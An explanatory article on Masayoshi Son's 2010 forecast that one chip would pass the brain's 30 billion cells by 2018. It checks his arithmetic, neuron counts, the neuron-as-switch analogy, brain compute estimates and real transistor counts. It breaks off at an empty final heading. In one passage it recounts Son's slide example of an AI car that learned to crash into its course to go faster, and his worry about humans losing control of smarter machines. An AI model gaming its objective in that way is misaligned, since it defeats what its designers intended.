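# Masayoshi Son's 2010 forecast that computers would surpass the human brain

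## What did Son forecast in June 2010, and for which dates?

On 25 June 2010, Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of the Japanese company SoftBank, forecast that by 2018 a single computer chip would hold more transistors than the human brain has cells. He expected machines that teach themselves, which he called "brain computers", to follow, and chips to continue to extend their lead over the brain for three centuries. He made the forecast in Tokyo after SoftBank's annual shareholders' meeting, during a presentation on the company's future called the "Next 30-Year Vision".

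Son was 52 at the time. He had founded SoftBank in 1981, made his name in software distribution and computer magazines, and taken the company into broadband in 2001 and into mobile phones in 2006, when it bought Vodafone's Japanese business. By 2010 mobile phones were most of SoftBank's business. According to SoftBank's *Consolidated Financial Report* (2010), the group had net sales of ¥2.76 trillion in the year to March 2010, and its mobile segment had sales of ¥1.70 trillion. It had 21.9 million mobile subscribers, 19.5% of the Japanese market, and the iPhone was attracting more. Its other large segments were broadband, fixed-line telephony, online shopping and the web portal Yahoo Japan, and none of them was a chip business. Son still runs the company, and according to Jiji Press' *Masayoshi Son Vows to Lead SoftBank Group for Another Decade*, he told shareholders in June 2026 that he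 would stay for another 10 or 15 years.

Son gave the talk in Hall A of the Tokyo International Forum. SoftBank's *[Live streaming] Next 30-Year Vision* (2010) invited 1,000 people by lottery to join the shareholders, and the company streamed the event online. Son spoke in Japanese for two hours, using a deck of 133 slides by Quartz's count. The talk followed a year of discussion among some 20,000 employees, according to SoftBank's official English text of the vision. Son had also put questions to the public on Twitter, and received more than 2,500 replies a day when he asked for the saddest thing in life. Much of the talk is accordingly about loneliness and happiness. The forecasts come in the middle, between a statement of philosophy and a business strategy. Son first described the world in 300 years, then the world in 30.

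### Transistors and brain cells

A transistor is an electronic switch on a chip that is either on or off. A neuron, which Son called a "brain cell", is a nerve cell that sends electrical pulses. It influences other neurons through junctions called synapses, and typically has thousands of them. Son compared transistors with neurons because he thought both worked in binary, on or off, but this comparison is open to serious objections. He put the number of cells in the human cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, at about 30 billion.

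Son estimated when chips would pass that number using Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noted in 1965 that the count was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to every two. The trend reflects what the industry has managed to make, and nothing in physics guarantees that it will continue. Son calculated that a chip would exceed 30 billion transistors in 2018. He said he had done the same calculation 20 years before, around 1990, and got the same answer.

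Son placed this in a longer history of falling computing costs. An English slide in *SoftBank Next 30-Year Vision* (Son, 2010) compares how many calculations a second $1,000 bought at different times. The chart starts with the Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a mechanical computer, at 0.000006 and ends with the microprocessors of 2010 at 20 billion. Son gave the improvement as 3.5 quadrillion (3,500 trillion) times in 100 years.

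The table lists Son's dated claims about chips. He gave the transistor counts for 2010, 2018 and 2040. The later counts follow from his ratios and his figure of 30 billion brain cells.

| Date | Transistors on one chip | Compared with the brain's 30 billion cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3 billion | one tenth |
| 2018 | more than 30 billion | "Exceeds human brain" |
| 2040 | 3 quadrillion (3 × 10^15) | 100,000 times |
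| about 2100 | 3 × 10^30 | 10^20 times |
| about 2200 | 3 × 10^50 | 10^40 times |
| about 2300 | 3 × 10^70 | 10^60 times |

The official English text agrees with the slides on the figure for a century ahead, which it writes as 100 quintillion, or 10^20. Its ratio for 2040 is also 100,000, but it refers to "computer chips", whereas the slide makes clear that Son was counting transistors. Some press accounts are even less accurate. CNN, for example, gave the ratio for 2040 as 100.

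These numbers imply more than one rate of growth. Son had transistor counts rising a millionfold in 30 years, which means doubling every 18 months, and his factor of 10^20 per century implies the same pace. At that pace, a chip with 3 billion transistors in 2010 would reach 30 billion in 2015. Even at the usual two years per doubling, it would get there in early 2017, so 2018 was the most cautious of his figures. His figure for 2040 was much bolder, since doubling every two years from 3 billion gives about 98 trillion transistors by then, or about 3,300 times Son's count of brain cells, while his slide showed 100,000 times.

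The table ends with a chip of 3 × 10^50 transistors, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Son labelled the slide with these numbers a "hypothesis", and in the official text he said that even if the count did not grow by 100 quintillion times, computers would without doubt far exceed the capability of human brain cells. He used the numbers to give a sense of proportion. Another slide ranks living things by their number of brain cells, with 1 for an amoeba, 1 million for an insect, 8 billion for a chimpanzee and 30 billion for a human. In the talk, which Quartz quotes in translation, he said that people have only 30,000 times as many brain cells as insects, yet look down on them. In 100 years, he said, people would rank further below a single chip than amoebas now rank below people.

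Son also said that a shift of several years in the timing would be "within the margin of error". He made the remark just after the 100-year figure and did not tie it to any one date. An error of several years matters little in a forecast for 2100, but the 2018 forecast looked only eight years ahead, so a four-year delay would make the wait 50% longer.

### The brain computer

More transistors alone do not make a machine that learns, and Son treated learning as a further step. Ordinary computers follow the design of the mathematician John von Neumann, in which a processor carries out instructions stored in memory. Son pointed out that such a machine can calculate only after someone has programmed it, whereas a brain computer would program itself. His slide defines a brain computer as "a system which automatically acquires data and algorithms" (step-by-step procedures). He also called it a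 "learning computer" and described the data as its knowledge and the algorithms as its wisdom.

He thought half of this had already begun. He said Yahoo and Google were gathering data automatically through their search engines, and that it was only a matter of time before the same happened elsewhere.

By this definition, a machine that collects its own data and works out its own procedures is a brain computer, whatever its level of ability. Son separately predicted that within 300 years a capability exceeding the human brain would appear on Earth for the first time, and he called this the greatest paradigm shift in human history. He used "super-intelligence" for it in the official text and "extra-intelligence" on the slides. He expected computers at that stage to invent most new technologies and to work with people on problems that human wisdom had not solved, such as unknown viruses and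 major earthquakes. He added that combining a brain computer with motors would produce a robot that could help with disaster rescue, nursing and housework.

Son expected people to argue over whether humans should allow something smarter than themselves to exist, and whether they would lose control of it. He compared the dispute to the one over cloned sheep. One of his slides, in rough English, gives an example of what might go wrong. A car with AI had learned to crash into its driving course in order to go faster, which presumably nobody wanted.

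Son proposed giving machines the right kind of emotions. He counted emotion as a third function of the brain, besides knowledge and wisdom, and his slides matched it with the goal that the data and algorithms serve. He ranked emotions in levels, with hunger and the need for sleep at the bottom, the wish to fulfil oneself higher, and love at the top, where it restrains the cruder desires. Because he considered a brain that serves only its lower desires dangerous, he concluded that a computer with higher emotions would be easier to control, and that super-intelligence with "kindness" and "love" was the right path for brain computers. He did not explain how an engineer would build either into a machine, and he predicted that whether to let computers have emotion at all would be the biggest debate in history. According to Quartz, he told the audience that SoftBank wanted computers to live alongside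 people and make them happier, not to "mechanically achieve their goals".

### Where the 30-year date comes from

In June 2010, Son discussed brain computers in the 300-year part of his "Next 30-Year Vision" talk and did not promise them by 2040, despite the title. The closest he came to a date in the official text was to imagine that people 300 years in the future would take them for granted, which sets an outer limit but no date for the first one. He also told the audience that robots with brain-like computers might become commonplace within the next 300 years. In the same part of the talk, he discussed average lifespans of 200 years and chips, worn on the body, that would let people communicate by something like telepathy.

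Son said his picture of the world in 30 years might seem very realistic by comparison. Besides the 3 quadrillion transistors, he forecast that memory would grow a million times, from 32 gigabytes to 32 petabytes, and network speed 3 million times, from 1 gigabit to 3 petabits a second. A ¥30,000 handset would hold 500 billion songs, up from 6,400. (These figures don't match, since a million times more memory would hold 6.4 billion songs.) He also predicted shoes and glasses with chips in them, telemedicine and virtual-reality sightseeing, and said trucks would almost certainly stop delivering magazines, books and CDs. He mentioned artificial intelligence once in this part, saying that SoftBank meant to gather the knowledge and wisdom of humans and AI in the cloud, that is, on large computers reached over the internet. He gave no date for a machine that would teach itself.

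Son gave that date five months later, in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. SiliconANGLE's *Softbank’s Son on the Future of Thinking Machines* (2010), published on 12 November, quotes the newspaper's account. Son again started from 30 billion neurons working on and off like transistors. He said a learning machine would also need sensors for the equivalents of sight, touch, smell and sound, and enough memory to keep everything they recorded. It would also need a "massively parallel relational database", meaning a store of data that records how its items relate to one another and can work through many of those links at once.

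In Son's example, a baby has no fear of snakes. Children learn from others to fear death, and later they learn that a snake bite can kill. The brain connects the two lessons, and the child becomes afraid of snakes. He thought a database that made such connections would do the same. Once a learning computer had such a database, he told the newspaper, "eventually the chip is going to have real emotion and consciousness". By his estimate, engineers could build such a machine in 20 to 30 years, that is, between 2030 and 2040.

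The 30-year date comes from the November interview, and it differs from the June forecast in more than the number. It is the far end of a range, and the newspaper's paraphrase of Son says only that such a machine "could" exist by then. It also refers to a machine with feelings and consciousness, which is much more demanding than the brain computer in the June slides, which only had to acquire data and algorithms for itself. In June, Son treated emotion as something people would have to decide whether to give computers, but by November he described it as something that would develop once the database was in place.

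Son also qualified his forecasts as a whole. "We are not futurists," he said in June as he moved on to SoftBank's strategy, explaining that the point was to carry out the vision, not to predict the future accurately. He also used a slide to distinguish SoftBank from futurists on the grounds that it works to turn its vision into reality. This distinction suits the goals he announced next, a group of 5,000 companies and a market value of ¥200 trillion within 30 years, and it may suit brain computers, which SoftBank could hope to finance. It qualifies the forecast for 2018 less, because SoftBank had no chip business in 2010 and the number of transistors on a chip would rise or stall whatever the company did.

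## Why did he compare transistors with neurons, and does the comparison hold?

Son wanted to measure brains and chips in the same unit, so he treated neurons and transistors as on-off switches. According to SoftBank's official text, he said that brain cells work by "exactly the same mechanism" as transistors. If both are switches, brains and chips can be compared by how many they have, and chips gain over time because only the number of transistors grows. Son made this point at a trade fair in Barcelona in 2017, where, according to Futurism, he said that people had had the same number of neurons for thousands of years, whereas chips would have a million times more transistors within 30 years.

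The argument has four steps:

1. Brain cells and transistors are both on-off switches.
2. The human brain has about 30 billion of these cells.
3. The number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially, so it will pass 30 billion and keep rising.
4. A machine with far more switches than the brain will become more capable than the brain.

The date depends on the number of neurons in the brain and how fast the number of transistors on a chip grows. Whether the date matters depends on the other two claims, that neurons are switches and that more switches bring more ability.

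### How fast chips would have to grow

A quantity that rises by a factor F in t years doubles every t × log 2 ÷ log F years. For Son's millionfold rise in 30 years, this gives the underlying doubling time of 18 months (30 × 0.301 ÷ 6 = 1.5 years). The table also applies the formula to his other figures.

| Period | Rise in transistors | Doublings | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2040 | 1,000,000 times | 19.9 | 18 months |
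| 2010 to 2018 | 10 times | 3.3 | 29 months |
| 2018 to 2040 | 100,000 times | 16.6 | 16 months |
| Each century after 2100 | 10^20 times | 66.4 | 18 months |

For Son to be exactly right about both 2018 and 2040, the number of transistors on a chip would have had to grow more slowly than Moore's law for eight years and then almost twice as fast for the next 22. He gave no reason to expect this. He probably took 2018 from his older calculation and got the 2040 figure by multiplying 3 billion by a million.

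The older calculation, from about 1990, fits Moore's law well. At two years per doubling, 30 billion transistors in 2018 correspond to 1.8 million in 1990, and Intel's leading processor at that time, the 486, had 1.2 million. Son got the same answer in 2010 because chips had kept roughly to the trend for 20 years. The agreement between the two calculations was good evidence for the trend, but not for the choice to compare transistors with neurons.

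The trend cannot last for the centuries that Son projected. If each of the 3 × 10^30 transistors in his chip for about 2100 were a single silicon atom, the chip would weigh about 140 tonnes. On the same assumption, his chip for 2300 would have about 700 trillion times the mass of the Sun. A large processor contains roughly a gram of silicon, or about 2 × 10^22 atoms. At Son's pace, a chip would have more transistors than that by about 2074. Real transistors need many atoms each, so the trend would reach this limit sooner.

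Even the 2040 figure of 3 quadrillion transistors would be hard to reach. The largest chip that manufacturers print in one piece is about 8 square centimetres. If the transistors were spread over it in one layer, each would have a square half a nanometre wide, or about two silicon atoms across, so manufacturers would have to stack them in a great many layers.

The official text also gives much lower figures: a million times the brain by 2100, a million squared by 2200 and a million cubed by 2300. At one atom per transistor, the 2300 chip would then weigh only 1.4 tonnes. But these figures hardly fit the forecast for 2040, because the number of transistors on a chip would grow only tenfold between 2040 and 2100. They are probably a slip, since Son's slides give the far larger ratios.

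### How many neurons the brain has

Thirty billion is too low for the whole brain. Textbooks in 2010 usually gave 100 billion, but that number had no good source either. Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009) recalled in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that most senior neuroscientists in an informal 2007 survey believed it, but none could cite an original reference. Her group published the first direct count in 2009. The researchers turned the tissue of four men's brains into a uniform suspension, counted the cell nuclei that carried a protein typical of neurons, and got an average of 86 billion neurons. Only 19% of these, about 16 billion, were in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Most of the others were in the cerebellum, a smaller structure at the back.

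The figure of 86 billion neurons is less certain than its wide use suggests, because it comes from only four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, worked out the individual counts from the published statistics. They ranged from 79 to 95 billion, and with so few brains the true average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count Goriely found covered five elderly women and put the average between 61 and 73 billion. Brain weight, age or errors in the method might explain the gap, but nobody has established which.

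But Son was speaking only of the cerebrum, for which 30 billion neurons is high but defensible. BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, cites a 1997 study by Pakkenberg and Gundersen that found an average of 21 billion neurons, with a range of 15 to 31 billion, in the neocortex, which is nearly all of the cortex. The same entry adds 5 to 8 billion for other structures in the forebrain, which brings the average to between 26 and 29 billion. Other counts are lower. A 2024 review, *The uniqueness of the human brain*, lists three studies whose averages for the cortex are 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion.

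Neither the slides nor the official text gives a source for the 30 billion, but the figure was in circulation. In an interview with Kruglinski (2009), *What Makes You Uniquely "You"?*, the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman said the human cortex alone has 30 billion neurons. He also said that the brain should not be compared to a computer. Son may have taken the figure from a similar popular account. His slides call 30 billion the "number of brain cells", without limiting it to the cerebrum.

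According to Futurism, Son responded to this discrepancy in 2017 by saying that the exact number did not matter. It does make little difference to the crossing date, the year in which one chip first holds more transistors than the brain has neurons. The table starts from his figure of 3 billion transistors per chip in mid-2010 and shows when a chip would pass various counts, including the number of synapses.

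| What one counts | Number | Doubling every two years | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the cortex | 16 billion | 2015 | 2014 |
| Son's brain cells | 30 billion | 2017 | 2015 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion | 2020 | 2017 |
| Synapses, low estimate | 100 trillion (10^14) | 2040 | 2033 |
| Synapses, high estimate | 1 quadrillion (10^15) | 2047 | 2038 |

Using 86 billion instead of 30 billion delays the date by two or three years. Goriely's range, from 61 to 99 billion, covers less than a year and a half of growth at two years per doubling. Counting synapses instead of cells makes a much larger difference, of 18 to 30 years. The official text says that synapses work on or off, so by his own reasoning Son should have counted those. His 3 quadrillion transistors for 2040 would still be three times the high estimate for synapses, but the crossover would not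 have fallen in 2018.

### Why a neuron is not a switch

Neurons do resemble switches in one way. A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites, and each signal slightly raises or lowers the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron sends an electrical pulse, or spike, down its output fibre. Neuroscientists have traditionally treated the spike as all-or-nothing, which fits Son's description.

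Most of the influences that lead a neuron to spike vary in degree. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed the evidence for the funder Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. The effect of an arriving spike on the receiving neuron depends on the strength, or weight, of the synapse between them. The weight changes with the past activity of both neurons, which is part of how the brain learns. Chance also affects whether a spike releases the chemical that carries the signal across the synapse. The probability is below 10% at some synapses and above 90% at others. The effect on the receiving neuron then fades, so it matters whether several signals arrive together. Neurons also influence each other through chemicals that spread more widely and through direct electrical junctions.

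Researchers disagree about how many distinct strengths a synapse can have. Carlsmith cites work suggesting that some have as few as two, and other work that implies at least 26. With only two, a synapse would be rather like the on-off device Son had in mind. But a typical neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so even with two strengths each, they would hold thousands of bits, while a switch holds one.

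Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how complex an artificial neural network must be to imitate a single neuron. They began with a very simple model neuron that keeps a running total of its inputs, which gradually decays, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. This is the closest model in neuroscience to Son's idea of a brain cell. A network with a single hidden unit predicted the model neuron's spikes almost perfectly, to the millisecond.

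The researchers then fed random signals to a detailed computer model of a rat cortical neuron, including its full tree of dendrites, and trained networks of many sizes to predict when it would fire. A good match required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. It scored 0.991 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and it accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. The 2021 journal version of *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* gives the required depth as five to eight layers.

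Much of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse whose response depends on the local voltage and therefore on activity at neighbouring synapses. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the model, one hidden layer was enough. They also examined a single branch with nine synapses and found that its response depended on whether the synapses were activated in order towards the cell body or away from it.

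These results do not mean that one neuron is equivalent to a fixed number of artificial units. The experiment used a simulated neuron, and Beniaguev and colleagues point out that a smaller network than theirs might do as well. The brain also may not use every detail of a neuron's behaviour. But the gap between one hidden unit and seven layers is large, and it may be larger in people. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) compared models of a human and a rat neuron and found the human one harder to imitate at every network depth tested.

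### Transistors as a rough measure of computing power

Son's comparison makes more sense as a rough guide to computing power. A chip with more transistors can usually do more arithmetic per second, and researchers have estimated how much arithmetic it would take to do what the brain does. If a neuron and a transistor contribute similar amounts of computing power, comparing their numbers gives a reasonable estimate even though they work differently.

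The roboticist Hans Moravec made a well-known estimate of the brain's computing power, starting from the retina because its function is comparatively simple. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion (10^14) instructions a second, or about 1,000 for each of 100 billion neurons. The scaling is the weak point, because the rest of the brain may not work like the retina.

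Carlsmith's main method instead starts from the synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second. If each spike needs one arithmetic operation, to add the synapse's weight to the neuron's voltage, the brain's computation amounts to 10^13 to 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Allowing for more complicated neurons and for learning raises the top of the range to 10^17. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough with the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed, but warned that the science was "very far from settled".

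These estimates can be used to check Son's one-for-one comparison, which he did not do himself. Carlsmith puts Nvidia's V100, a chip with about 21 billion transistors, at roughly 10^14 FLOP/s, or nearly 5,000 operations a second per transistor. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s divided among 86 billion neurons, is about 100 to 1 million operations a second per neuron. The transistor figure falls within this range because two large differences roughly cancel out. A transistor does far less than a neuron each time it acts, but it can switch more than a billion times a second, while an average neuron may fire once a second or less.

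The match is partly luck, because the range spans a factor of 10,000 and the output per transistor depends on how fast a chip runs and how much of it does arithmetic. Matching the brain also requires memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory supplied with a V100. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every step because it lacked the memory to store its synaptic weights, an estimated 10,000 terabytes.

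### From computing power to learning

Son's last step, from more switches to more ability, has some support in biology. In his slide ranking living things by brain cells, he assumed that animals with more cells are cleverer. Herculano-Houzel argues that the absolute number of neurons is a better guide to a species' cognitive abilities than brain size relative to the body. The capuchin monkey has a smaller brain than the capybara, a large rodent (52 grams against 75), but a wider range of behaviour. This fits the argument because primates pack more neurons into a given amount of brain. But these comparisons are between animals, whose brains are all made of neurons and have evolved ways of learning. A chip has no built-in way of learning, and adding transistors does not give it one.

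The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Simulating 302 neurons takes little computing power by modern standards, yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. The obstacle was that researchers did not know enough about what the neurons do. Even complete access to a system may not be enough to understand it. In a 2017 study that Carlsmith describes, Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter everything. They found interesting patterns but no meaningful account of how the chip processed information.

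Moravec offers a better defence of Son's reasoning. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he argued that the growth of computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines, so computing power is necessary but not sufficient. Machine learning strengthens this argument because training uses computing power and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write by hand. More transistors can therefore help to produce the missing software as well as run it.

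Training a network, however, takes much more computation than using it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 operations to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. A chip that can match the brain's speed may therefore be far too slow to train a system that matches the brain's abilities. Extra computing power also doesn't help until researchers find a training method that works, and the number of transistors can't be used to predict when they will.

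According to Ubergizmo, Son acknowledged at a 2015 event in Tokyo that computing power does not translate directly into intelligence, but he thought there was a good chance that software would improve at the same time.

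## Did a chip pass 30 billion transistors in 2018?

Probably no chip passed 30 billion transistors in 2018. Intel said in April of that year that its Stratix 10 chip contained about 30 billion, which would match Son's forecast, but this count was probably too high. Other figures for the chip suggest about 17 billion. The first processors with a well-supported count above 30 billion appeared in 2019.

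The Stratix 10 is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the customer can rearrange after it leaves the factory. Engineers use FPGAs in telecoms equipment and to test designs for other chips. They are often the largest chips a factory makes, because they consist of one unit repeated many times and can tolerate some manufacturing faults (Cutress, 2019, *Intel's EMIB Now Between Two High TDP Die*).

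### Intel's figure

Intel (2018) said on 18 April that the chip had "about 30 billion transistors", more than triple the number in the processors of the fastest laptops and desktops. TelecomTV's *Intel chip performs 10 trillion calculations per second* (2018) reproduced the statement. Son had forecast more than 30 billion, so "about 30 billion" does not settle whether the chip passed that number. Some press reports changed "about" to "over", including Synek's *Intel Stratix chip performs over 10 trillion calculations per second*.

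Intel did not say whether its count was for the die, a single piece of silicon, or the package, the finished part, which may join several dies. A Stratix 10 package has a large central die surrounded by up to six smaller dies (Cutress, 2018, *Intel Launches Stratix 10 TX*), which are mostly for communication.

The estimate of some 30 billion transistors dates from 2015, when the FPGA maker Altera was still developing the Stratix 10 and Intel had just agreed to buy the company. An Altera marketing manager gave Gazettabyte the figure, "extrapolating" from the largest chip in Altera's previous Arria family, which had 6.4 billion transistors and 1.15 million logic elements, the basic units of an FPGA. The Stratix 10 was to have up to 5.5 million logic elements.

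Intel was not yet selling a chip of that size in 2018. Its largest FPGA until late 2019 had 2.75 million logic elements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Introduces World's Largest FPGA With 43.3 Billion Transistors*. That is half the planned number, so the same extrapolation gives about 15 billion transistors. Published specifications for the die give a similar figure, 17 billion transistors on 560 square millimetres.

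Intel's next model also makes 30 billion hard to believe. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Launches Stratix 10 GX 10M; 10M LEs, Two Massive Interconnected Dies* gives 43.3 billion transistors for a package with two new dies, each with almost twice as many logic elements as the older one. Each of these larger dies therefore has fewer than 22 billion transistors. Fitting 30 billion on a 560-square-millimetre die would also require a density of 54 million per square millimetre. In a presentation for Intel, Mistry (2017) gave 37.5 million for logic circuits made with the same generation of manufacturing technology, which would put 21 billion on the die. Memory circuits can be denser than logic, so Mistry's figure is not a strict limit, but Tom's Hardware estimated the density of the 2019 model at only about 31 million.

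Counting the whole package doesn't explain the 30 billion figure. Six communication dies would need more than 2 billion transistors each to supply the missing 13 billion, which is a lot for such small parts. Some versions of the Stratix 10 also include stacks of memory, but a single 4-gigabyte stack has about 34 billion transistors, so the total would be well over 30 billion. Intel most likely repeated the estimate from 2015.

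### The first chips above 30 billion

The leading mainstream chips of 2018 had well under 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's V100, a graphics processor that many AI researchers used, had about 21 billion. AMD's first Epyc, a server processor from 2017, had 19.2 billion across four dies, and AMD's Ryzen desktop processor had 4.8 billion. The table shows when each kind of chip passed Son's threshold.

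| Kind of chip | First above 30 billion | Year | Transistors | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA or similar | Xilinx Versal VC1902 | 2019 | 37 billion | 1 |
| Server processor | AMD Epyc, second generation | 2019 | 39.5 billion | 9 |
| Graphics processor | Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 54.2 billion | 1 |
| Laptop processor | Apple M1 Pro | 2021 | 33.7 billion | 1 |

In August 2019, Xilinx, Intel's main rival in FPGAs, also announced the VU19P, which had 35 billion transistors across four dies. Amazon's Graviton2, a server processor announced that December, had about 30 billion on one die, so it is as hard to tell whether it passed the threshold as it would have been with Intel's claim. The A100 was the first mainstream chip to pass 30 billion by a wide margin on a single die.

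Phones have taken longer to reach 30 billion. Qualcomm's leading phone processor of 2025, the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, had 24 billion transistors. Apple's basic laptop chip of 2024, the M4, had 28 billion.

### Memory chips and whole wafers

If memory chips count, some had passed 30 billion transistors before Son made his forecast. Flash memory stores data in transistors, often two or more bits in each, and manufacturers stack several dies in one package. By 2008 Toshiba had a package that stored 256 gigabits, which takes about 128 billion transistors at two bits each. In 2010 Intel and Micron began producing a single flash die that stored 64 gigabits in about 34 billion transistors. Son put the 2010 figure at 3 billion, so he must have meant processors.

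Memory also complicates the count for graphics processors, because manufacturers often put it in the same package. Nvidia's P100, released in 2016, had 15 billion transistors in the processor, but about 150 billion including its 16 gigabytes of memory. Counted with its memory, the P100 passed both Son's figure of 30 billion and the brain's 86 billion neurons two years before his 2018 date.

Manufacturers normally print many dies on a silicon disc called a wafer and then cut them apart. The American company Cerebras makes wafer-scale chips by leaving most of the wafer in one piece and connecting the printed areas to one another. Its first such chip, in 2019, had 1.2 trillion transistors, 40 times Son's figure. It fits his description of one chip because it is a single piece of silicon that does calculations, although it is about 57 times the area of the V100.

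The next table gives the crossing dates for several thresholds. The "one die" column leaves out wafer-scale chips, and the first two columns leave out separate memory.

| Threshold | One die | One package | Wafer-scale chip | Flash package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 billion (neurons in the cortex) | 2017, Nvidia V100 | 2015, Xilinx VU440 | 2019 | by 2008 |
| 30 billion (Son's brain cells) | 2019, Xilinx Versal | 2019, AMD Epyc | 2019 | by 2008 |
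| 86 billion (neurons in the whole brain) | 2023, Apple M3 Max | 2022, Apple M1 Ultra | 2019 | by 2008 |
| 100 trillion (synapses, low estimate) | not yet | not yet | not yet | not yet |

If Intel's figure were right and referred to the die, the dates for 30 billion in the first two columns would both move from 2019 to 2018. Nvidia's H100 came close to the 86-billion-neuron threshold in 2022 with 80 billion transistors, but the first ordinary die to pass it was the M3 Max, a laptop processor with 92 billion. Single dies reached the three neuron thresholds two or three years later than they would have if transistor counts had doubled every two years from Son's starting figure.

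### When one chip reached 10^15 operations a second

The Stratix 10 was a poor match for the brain in computing power, even if it had 30 billion transistors. Intel gave its speed as 10 trillion floating-point operations a second (10^13 FLOP/s), a hundredth of the 10^15 that Carlsmith considered more likely than not to be enough. Nvidia's V100 could do about 125 trillion when multiplying grids of 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 32-bit numbers used for Intel's figure but good enough for most AI training. In 32-bit arithmetic, the V100 could do about 16 trillion.

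Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor to reach 10^15 FLOP/s. It could do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers and 0.99 × 10^15 with 16-bit numbers. These figures exclude a feature that doubles the advertised speed by skipping zeros. In the 64-bit format common in scientific computing, it reached only about 0.07 × 10^15. AMD's MI300X, a package of several dies from late 2023, comfortably passed 10^15 in 16-bit arithmetic.

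A chip with roughly the computing power that Carlsmith estimated for the brain therefore arrived in 2022 or 2023, depending on the format. Cerebras reached that level sooner if wafer-scale chips count. In 2020 researchers measured its first chip at 0.86 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about a third of its peak speed, in a physics calculation.

### Progress toward 3 quadrillion transistors

The table compares Son's 18-month doubling with two slower rates, all starting from 3 billion transistors in 2010. The "tenfold in eight years" column continues the growth rate that his forecast for 2018 required.

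| Year | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every two years | Tenfold in eight years | Large graphics processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 119 billion | 48 billion | 30 billion | 21 billion (V100) |
| 2020 | 300 billion | 96 billion | 53 billion | 54 billion (A100) |
| 2026 | 4.75 trillion | 768 billion | 300 billion | 336 billion (Rubin) |
| 2030 | 30 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 950 billion | about 1 trillion (projected) |
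| 2040 | 3,000 trillion | 98 trillion | 17 trillion | |

Rubin, Nvidia's graphics processor for 2026, has 336 billion transistors, a fourteenth of what Son's path to 2040 requires by now. Chips on that path would have had that many in 2020. Transistor counts have grown at close to the slowest of the three rates, the one implied by his 2018 forecast. If that growth continues, the largest graphics packages will have about 17 trillion transistors in 2040, less than 1% of Son's figure, and will reach 100 trillion, the low estimate for synapses, around 2046.

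Chipmakers' projections are in line with the slower rate. In 2022 Intel set a goal of a trillion transistors in one package by 2030. In 2023 TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's leading chips, projected the same number, and about 200 billion for a single die. On Son's path a chip would have 30 trillion by 2030.

Graphics processors have kept even to this pace only because manufacturers started joining dies. As Cutress noted, an ordinary chip larger than the printing limit of about 8 square centimetres has to combine several pieces. The V100 was already at about that limit in 2017. The A100 was almost the same size but had 2.5 times as many transistors per square millimetre, and the H100 increased that density by another 50%. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, joined two large dies in one package, for a total of 208 billion transistors. Rubin also has two large dies, with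 two smaller ones for communication, so neither large die can have more than 168 billion. That maximum is about three times the A100's count six years earlier, whereas Son's rate would have given sixteen times.

The wafer-scale chip comes much closer to the growth Son forecast. Cerebras's third version, the WSE-3 of 2024, has 4 trillion transistors, more than twice what his rate required that year and 84% of what it requires in 2026. But most of that count comes from using nearly a whole wafer, which is a one-time gain. Between the first version and the third, the number of transistors doubled about every two and a half years, and Cerebras can't make the chip much larger without larger wafers.

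To get from Rubin's 336 billion transistors to 3 quadrillion by 2040, the number in a package would have to rise almost 9,000-fold in 14 years, or double every 13 months. The densest processors of recent years have somewhat under 200 million transistors per square millimetre. Without an increase in density beyond 200 million, 3 quadrillion transistors would cover 15 square metres of silicon, which is more than 200 standard 30-centimetre wafers even if none of the silicon were wasted. At the WSE-3's lower density, it would take 750 of Cerebras's chips.

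Manufacturers could reduce the area by building upwards, as they already do with flash memory. A flash die that Micron introduced in 2022 has 232 layers and nearly 5 billion transistors per square millimetre, about 25 times the density of the best processors. At that density, 3 quadrillion transistors would still need about nine wafers. Processors are also much harder to build this way, because their transistors switch constantly and heat from the inner layers has to escape through the outer ones.

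## Have computers that teach themselves and surpass people arrived?

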